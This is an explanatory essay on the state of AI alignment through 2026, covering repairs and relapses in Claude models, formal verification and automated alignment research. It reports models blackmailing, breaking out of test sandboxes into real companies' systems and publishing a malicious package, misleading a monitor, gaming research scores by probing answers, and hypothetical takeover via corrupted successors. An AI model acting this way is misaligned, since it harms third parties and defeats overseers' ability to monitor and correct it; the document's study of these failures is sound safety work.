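Staff used simple repairs to deal with agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts such as blackmail by a model working on its own. They made example answers, practice tasks for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the scoring system, and they did not need a theory of how goals form. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the behaviour fell to essentially zero in tests, and it had not returned by January 2026.

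Leike concludes that the models' awareness of being tested had some effect, but a small one compared with the improvement. The new data could have taught the models to recognise the tests. To check this, Leike's team examined the internals of Opus 4.5 and traced much of its awareness of testing to one set of training data. After they removed that data, the model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should have behaved worse.

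Leike says his team works "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Staff rely on this when they write training data, read records of a model's work and judge whether a repair has helped. When a model's work becomes too advanced for people to follow, staff will be trying to raise a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike hopes to hand much of this research to AI systems.

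Leike adds that simple changes could also make a model malicious, and that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. So easy repair is reassuring only if the people who control the training want a safe model.

### Repairs and relapses in 2026

At first, the record of 2026 seemed to continue the earlier pattern. Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests, compared with 25% for a model two generations older, according to *Overview*, from the same online notes. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model but also probably its greatest misalignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. In April, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged them tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones.

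In June Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8's. It rated the risk from Mythos 5's misalignment "very low" (Anthropic, 2026), and in July it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and nine days later it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

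All four incidents happened in hacking exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a target machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public store from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

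In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. Its later assessment was harsher. Staff edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and reran it from points in the middle of the episode. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

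Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company had reported milder forms of both faults before. The audits before release gave no warning of anything this serious, because nobody had tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic then started the loop again by rebuilding the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Staff never found a single root cause, but they found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test they had kept out of training. In September Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

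By November the figures were much better. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely and often criticises them, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk was still low.

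Repair works, but faults also return. Anthropic achieved a twelvefold fall in a few months without a theory. However, the 39% came from a model that Anthropic had released after a year of successful repairs, including the one that reduced agentic misalignment to zero in one set of scenarios. A related fault was developing outside those scenarios.

Smaller regressions are common too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or claim to have finished work it hadn't done, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent models and a little more willing than Opus 5 to help with harmful requests. Anthropic found a similar mix in Claude Sonnet 5, which flattered people much less than its predecessor but complied slightly more often with harmful standing instructions. Developers correct one behaviour by adjusting the same weights that produce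 all the others, so they have to keep running the old tests.

### Whether the hard cases have arrived

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) responds to the optimists. Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment work, agrees that present models are pretty well aligned. But he argues that success with them is little evidence about the cases that made people expect alignment to be hard.

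Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to solving P versus NP, a deep open question in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to manage it. He thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because people may not always be able to read what a model did and see whether it was wrong, as they have so far. He divides the danger from badly chosen goals into three parts.

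| How a model could acquire bad goals | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 that this would be catastrophic | What he thought by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining produces them on its own | 5–10% | It hadn't happened, and he cut the estimate to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It had happened, but in forms that were easy to spot |
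| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards gaining power | 20–25% | Developers had done too little of this training to find out |

The bad characters seen in models so far are crude. A model that blackmails an engineer and explains its reasons in writing is behaving like a villain in a story about AI, and Hubinger thinks the behaviour comes from such stories. A more capable model could play a more capable character, including one that hides its aims well.

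He worries most about training models for jobs such as running a company for years. Money, influence and staying in charge help with almost any long-term plan, so this training would reward a model for seeking them. A model with long-term goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well in training, so that its developers would not change those goals. It would then score well, leaving no bad behavior for training to correct.

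The events of 2026 partly support Hubinger's view. The hacking runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, much longer than a chat, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. A person could still recognise these faults from the record. But the Mythos 5 case was harder than blackmail because the model's written reasons did not reliably predict what it would do, and staff needed experiments to discover this.

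The main counter-reply comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because models cost a great deal to build, they improve slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth. He also expects each aligned model to help developers check a successor that is only slightly more capable.

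Hubinger accepts that a sudden takeover by one model is unlikely, but he thinks a misaligned model could do lasting harm without one. Companies will use their models to build the next ones, and a model that quietly gave its successor the wrong goals could leave the takeover to a more capable system. Garriga-Alonso replies that developers would have plenty of time to examine a suspect model with the help of its predecessor. Both describe the same plan, and they disagree mainly about whether people would notice the failure in time to correct it. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for each view, since people survived and learned from every one, but one went unnoticed for about seven months.

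The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Expected harm depends on how often people use a model, how often it goes wrong and how much damage it does each time. In tests, destructive actions were about 31 times rarer with Mythos Preview than with the older Claude model. If people gave the newer model ten times as much work, and each mistake did five times as much damage, expected harm would still rise by more than half.

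Barak calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions, not measurements. Nobody has good figures for the damage in that calculation. His account still fits the evidence better than simple optimism or pessimism does, because it explains how Anthropic could call one model both its best aligned and its riskiest.

### Where the loop is under strain

People can repair an AI system only if they can see its faults, trust the tests, survive its failures and have enough time to fix it. All four conditions held fairly well for GPT-4o, but each is now somewhat harder to meet.

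People already rely heavily on machines to find faults. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January incident. The second covered about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Barak thinks the best news in AI safety is that models can monitor other models in this way, which works because they show little sign of scheming or covering for each other. But one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. In a December report for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

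Test results are harder to trust when a model can tell that it may be under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may behave better than it would in real use, so the test would undercount bad behaviour. According to the online notes on Mythos Preview, its evaluation awareness was about 30% higher than that of Opus 4.6, although much of the rise came from how it worded its refusals. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Its 3.1% result in the weakened sandbox is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

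Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how many would have stopped if the targets had been real. More realistic tests would help with both problems, although a model trained on many staged emergencies may learn to assume that emergencies are staged.

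So far people have survived the failures. AISI had its own incident, in which AI agents under test took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of the work by October. The damage was limited partly because the models kept to narrow tasks and did not try to hide what they did. The argument about the first critical try applies to systems with broader aims and more access, which developers might not get a chance to repair.

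Time is probably the condition under most strain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By 23 September the independent evaluator METR (2026) had judged an early version of Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident and had released several newer models by then. AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices that developers use to manage risk, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Engineers can speed up their own testing and repair, but they can't make competitors wait. Anthropic now supports a coordinated slowing of the most advanced AI development, partly to give safety research time to keep up.

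### What an engineer would fund

Someone who accepts this argument should fund work that finds faults earlier, such as searching test records as they come in, inventing situations that nobody has tried, and keeping some tests out of training so that their results remain informative. Developers should also publish their failures, since Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Outside investigators can help too. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its staff and records to examine the four incidents.

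Ordinary security deserves more of the budget than its low prestige might suggest. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the same behaviour in later trials.

Hubinger would also prepare for faults that people can't see. He wants researchers to build model organisms, which are small models deliberately trained to have a particular fault, and use them to test repairs. He would also use them to study training on long tasks before companies do much of it. He wants tools that read a model's internal workings, because a more capable model may get better at behaving well in a test without getting better at avoiding thoughts about the test. And he wants to predict how a given course of training will turn out, so that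 developers could trust the result even when they couldn't check it. People who hold the scientific view are asking for much of the same research.

Barak would devote much more computing power to honesty, monitoring, large groups of agents working together, and getting models to follow people's intentions. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea, and he thinks developers can't postpone those experiments because companies are already giving models increasingly important work.

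## Whether an engineer can guarantee safety

Retraining removes a fault after someone has found it, but regulators require the builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations to show in advance that certain failures won't happen, or will happen less often than an agreed rate. If AI developers could do the same, they wouldn't have to survive a failure in order to learn from it, and people who hold the engineering view could answer the argument about the first critical try.

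### What a guarantee consists of

To guarantee safety, an engineer needs a specification of what must or must not happen, a model of the system's surroundings, and a demonstration that the system meets the specification as long as the model is accurate.

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a baby's room between 18 and 22 °C. The engineer assumes that the room warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute with the heater on and cools by at most 0.05 °C a minute with it off. The thermostat checks the temperature once a minute and turns the heater on at 19 or below and off at 21 or above. Once the room is between 19 and 21, it can't get hotter than 21.1 or colder than 18.95. This holds on every night that fits the assumptions, including nights nobody has tested. If someone leaves a window open in January, the room may cool faster than the engineer assumed, in which case the calculation is still correct but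 doesn't apply to that room.

| Part of the guarantee | Thermostat | AI agent that pays a company's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stay between 18 and 22 °C | Pay what the company really owes and harm nobody in the process |
| Model of the surroundings | How fast the room warms and cools | How suppliers, staff, banks and fraudsters behave, and how they react to the agent |
| Demonstration | A few lines of arithmetic | An argument that covers every payment or message the agent might send |

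Every row in the table is harder for the agent. What the company owes may depend on a disputed contract, and fraudsters will look for anything missing from the model of their behavior.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should have to supply all three parts anyway. They doubt that testing can give enough confidence, since users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

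The proposal could work even if people never learn to understand the network or read its goals, because a separate program, the verifier, can check what the AI produces. For example, an AI might draw up a schedule for a power grid, and the verifier would test the schedule against the specification and the model of the grid before anyone used it.

That leaves the model and the specification. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, because they know the conditions an aircraft will meet. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that human users and the world economy may be too complicated to model by hand, so AI would have to help. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. But the wider the range, the more often the verifier will reject something harmless.

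Small errors in the model also add up. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, then a proof of safety over *n* steps supports a probability of safety of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A proof covering 1,000 steps supports 99.9% confidence in safety if the error per step is one in a million, but only about 37% if it is one in a thousand. An engineer might get the error down to one in a million for a heater, but it's hard to see how anyone could do so for an office full of people.

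Writing a specification can be just as difficult. Engineers routinely write one for a robot that must not hit anything. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on facts about the user's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

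*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that today's drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash or hurt anyone, although such proofs would be worth a great deal of money. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but it hasn't made it much easier to describe everything a proof would have to account for, such as every gust of wind and every child with a kite.

### A programme that changed course

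Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme, in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author. Its purpose was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

The agency changed the plan within two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for the programme because general models would soon have many of the same skills. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for writing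 and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

AI therefore got better at helping with proofs faster than Dalrymple had planned for, while an agreement to require proofs became less likely. This is some evidence that alignment is mainly a political problem, although nobody had yet shown that a gatekeeper would work for a general-purpose agent.

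### Proofs about code

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced the largest effort of this kind so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared components that programmers build into other software. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

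The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a claim about every input below a certain size. Claude wrote a proof of each claim, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked it. Nobody had to trust Claude's proofs, because the checker would reject a faulty one.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee. The guarantee covers 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and it assumes a simplified computer that has a fixed amount of memory and does one thing at a time. Within those limits, the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory, but it could still give a wrong answer.

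In November, Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties of the code that protects messages in the Signal app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read old messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the security properties and the processor. If those lines are wrong, the messages may be exposed even if the proof is valid.

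*Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the property people want and the specification, between the specification and the finished program, and between the program and what happens in reality. Proofs about machine code close the second gap. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*, when proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing the right specification and model. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, supports them. It found that automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones were usually well formed but often had the wrong meaning. For instance, a manager might ask for software that never pays a bill twice and get a rule against paying the same invoice number twice. The software would then pay a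 supplier twice if the same bill arrived under a new number.

### Why the proofs don't extend to a trained network

Someone could prove that the program running a chatbot never crashes, but the chatbot could still advise a user to drink bleach. The program only does the arithmetic, and the advice depends on the weights that training produced. Proving that the chatbot never gives bad advice would require an exact definition of bad advice and a way to trace how billions of weights produce it.

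*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a partial way round this, in which researchers extract some of what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they can verify. It compares the network to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how he recognises his mother. The method suits tasks like steering the rocket, but much of what people want from a chatbot, such as noticing that a user is upset, is more like recognising a face.

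Dalrymple also sees a use for proofs in training. A model asked to fix an invoice program could instead make it print the totals that ten tests expect. It would pass the tests, but it couldn't prove that the program was right for every invoice. Requiring a proof therefore makes cheating harder, though only on tasks where people can say exactly what a right answer is.

### Limits from computer science

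Großmann collects mathematical results that limit what any verifier can do. For a common type of network, for example, it is NP-complete to determine whether some input within a given range will push the output past a limit. Such an input is quick to check once found, but no known method can find one, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time for every network. Each unit in these networks is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 units has more conceivable combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clever method can skip most of them in many cases, but no known method always can.

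No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no method can answer it correctly for every program. Großmann cites recent work that extends this result to alignment, concluding that no general procedure can decide whether AI systems able to run any computation have a given alignment property.

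These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every system, but they don't show that any particular system is unsafe or that nobody can prove it safe. Checking programs for crashes is undecidable in general too, but Claude still did it for 239 cases. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to check. For example, a bank could prove that its payment software never releases more than £10,000 a day, whatever an AI agent asks for, without proving anything about the agent.

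Großmann accepts that narrow guarantees are possible, but replies that a guarantee for open-ended use must also cover rare and difficult cases. He adds that the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues propose depend on an accurate model of a world that keeps changing. The second point is more serious in practice. The bank can verify that payments stay within its spending limit, but not that every payment under the limit is honest.

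### Rare failures and shared causes

Where engineers can't rule out a failure, they try to make it rare. The figures in the next two calculations are illustrations, not measurements.

If AI agents take a billion actions a day and one in a million is dangerous, they take a thousand dangerous actions a day.

Now suppose that three safeguards check every action, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same action with probability

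0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Of the thousand dangerous actions a day, about one would get through every three years. But suppose that in one case per thousand a shared cause defeats all three safeguards at once. The combined miss rate is then about one in a thousand, and roughly one dangerous action gets through every day.

In the second situation, improving each safeguard hardly helps. If each missed only 0.1% instead of 1%, the combined miss rate would still be about one in a thousand, because the shared cause would account for nearly all of it. Three AI monitors could easily share a weakness if they came from the same company, learned from similar data or read the same explanation from the agent they were checking. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led one monitor to classify a real attack as a simulation, and it might have misled two more. Dalrymple and colleagues require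 independence when they multiply failure rates in this way, and their example is a self-driving car that detects objects with different kinds of sensor.

### Safety beyond the component

Safeguards may also fail together because of a decision by managers. In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had several safeguards, and multiplying their failure rates would have given a very small number. But the plant was losing money and its managers had been cutting costs. They had shut down the refrigeration that kept the tank cool, and the tower that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service.

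The engineer Nancy Leveson discusses Bhopal in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a central work in the system safety tradition. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the operators, managers and regulators, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The sensors in the legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, the software treated the signal as a landing, and the engines shut off about 40 metres above the ground. Testing the sensors and the software separately would not have revealed the fault.

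Roel Dobbe applies this tradition to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report. Dobbe argues that the field treats safety too much as a technical matter, and that people should design the organisation and its rules together with the technology instead of adding them later. The hacking incidents of 2026 support this, because Anthropic could not have learned from any proof about Claude that a supposedly closed test machine was connected to the internet.

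This doesn't turn alignment into a political problem, though, because disconnecting a test machine is ordinary management and system safety is a branch of engineering. Dobbe's argument mainly shows that alignment engineers have defined their job too narrowly. But a guarantee that covers the organisation has to include things nobody can prove, such as that staff won't switch off a slow monitor the week before a launch.

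Deciding how much risk is acceptable and who can enforce that limit is a political problem. Aviation regulators require that a failure able to destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can show that a design meets that figure, but they can't calculate whether it should be a billion or a million. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally set such limits for AI by collective deliberation, and Ammann wants research on how the people affected could take part. She also points out that a proof's usefulness depends on who is willing to act on it. If a verifier shows that an agent breaks its specification, the company can still release it unless somebody has the authority to stop it.

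## Whether AI systems can do the research

Theories of training, better tests and proofs all take research, and their advocates usually picture people doing it. Staff at the leading AI companies increasingly expect AI systems to do most of it. If they are right, people only have to build an AI researcher that is as good as the best human researchers and trustworthy enough to take over the work of aligning superintelligence.

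### A plan that outlived its team

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would build a roughly human-level alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align increasingly capable systems. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem". In an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he particularly wanted to hire engineers who hadn't worked much on alignment before.

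Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. He attributed the trouble to the company's priorities, so the episode is poor evidence about whether the plan could work. He took the plan with him to Anthropic.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is more explicit about what people can leave to machines. He writes that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely hard, but that his team only needs a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He argues that they should be able to follow its work because it is in their own field, and that if people could eventually have solved the whole problem, a machine with the same ability can too.

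Carlsmith supports the plan by comparing it with building an aligned superintelligence directly. Anyone who could do that could also build an aligned researcher of only human ability, so building the researcher first can't be harder. The researcher would also speed up the work that followed. The comparison doesn't show that people can build either one. They would still have to decide whether to trust the first AI researcher, and they couldn't leave that decision to the researcher itself.

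Leike reports that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. They therefore valued the tools highly, but less than the remaining 75–90% of their staff.

### A score that a machine can chase

Leike thinks automating alignment research can begin before AI systems have good scientific judgement, because researchers have developed numerical measures for several alignment problems. One is performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor.

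Suppose a small model is asked which of two answers a user would prefer, and it is right 60% of the time. A larger model trained on the correct choices would be right 80% of the time. Researchers instead train the larger model on the small model's choices, mistakes included, using some new method, and it reaches 72%. Then

PGR = (method score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score) = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 60%.

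The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for a system more capable than they are. A high PGR means the larger model has learned the intended task without copying most of the small model's mistakes.

A number like this makes research much easier to automate. An AI agent can try an idea, read the score and try another, so it doesn't need good judgement about which ideas will work. Many copies can do this at once without waiting for a person to judge each idea.

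*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, described an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods kept only the half of the training examples in which the weak model's choices best matched how the strong model already grouped similar answers. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they worked a combined 800 hours and could invent methods, while the people were adjusting old ones.

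The methods did not always work in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but the second best made programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods in training Claude Sonnet 4, they found no improvement beyond chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but each time they closed a loophole, the agents found another.

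### Repairs by machine

A larger experiment in August was closer to the everyday work of fixing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to remove ten faults, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. They measured each fault with three to five tests. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed, then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. This meant an agent couldn't do well by neglecting a test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

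The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers who took part.

Those 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, according to Anthropic, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. That contrast is misleading because it compares the best of more than 150 attempts in each run with the average of six people's first attempts, which they had no chance to revise after seeing results. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the figures as a direct comparison either. More surprisingly, they found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea.

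Anthropic also tried something closer to Leike's plan, in which a weaker model aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, closed 72%.

This is impressive, but there are three reasons for caution. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was aligning. The researchers picked the winning solution with the same kind of audit they used to score it. They also didn't check whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Hubinger expects the most dangerous goals to form.

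In the main experiment, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor could catch this partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing.

### Work that nobody can score

Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as PGR. Empirical research usually has no single number to improve, but researchers can still use experiments to find their mistakes. For example, a researcher who thinks that training on villains' speeches makes a model lie can train one model with the speeches and one without, compare the results, and use them to predict what a third will do. People have a good record of judging this kind of work in fields such as biology and physics, and Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles it.

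Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle before people have to act. One example is whether a plan for supervising a system cleverer than its supervisors is sound. People can only think and argue about such questions, as they do in philosophy and political debate, where disagreements last for centuries.

Alignment research is harder to hand to an AI model because developers can't tell good work from bad reliably enough to train the model to do it. Having experts grade its answers would partly teach it to please experts. People can usually trust a human colleague to be trying to find the truth, even when they can't check every step, but they have less reason to trust a model that was rewarded for approval during training.

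Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He suspects that building a trustworthy AI researcher mainly takes a lot of empirical work, and that AI systems could then run thousands of experiments on how to check conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests one such experiment. Researchers would take questions that specialists can answer, give non-specialists different kinds of AI help, and see which kinds lead them to the right answer. It is doubtful whether the best method would also work on questions that no specialist can answer.

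### Copies that make the same mistake

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mainly warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even if every AI agent doing the research was honest. Suppose ten papers by AI agents each conclude that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models acquire their character, they provide little more evidence than one would.

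If developers train AI systems by rewarding research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden motives in a file called "scheming_test" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Leike suggests asking models to repeat the most interesting results many times. This would reduce errors due to chance, but a reader's comment under his essay objects that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and copies of one model don't. Suppose five independent groups each have a one-in-five chance of misreading an experiment. The majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If five copies of a model have the same error rate but always misread the same experiments, the majority will be wrong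 20% of the time, and so will the majority of five thousand copies.

The Anthropic experiments show that copies of a model do produce similar ideas. In April, agents that weren't given different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In August, 98% of the methods proposed for reducing flattery used the same published technique. But that did little visible harm, since runs with more varied ideas scored no better. Bad ideas failed the tests however many agents favored them. Shared errors are most dangerous where there is no such test, as when someone has to decide what ten papers show when taken together.

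Independent people can share an error too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show how experiments eventually correct a field's bad judgement. In alignment, releasing a misaligned system could be the experiment that exposes the error. Using models from several companies would reduce the risk somewhat, although those models learn from much of the same text.

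### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

AI systems are strongest where a machine can check the answer, as with Claude's proofs about open-source code. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that they are also quickly solving very hard open problems in mathematics. A mathematical problem usually comes with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, but people can seldom give one for an alignment problem.

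AI agents can still fail at tasks whose results are easy to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, although engineers can test such code fairly directly.

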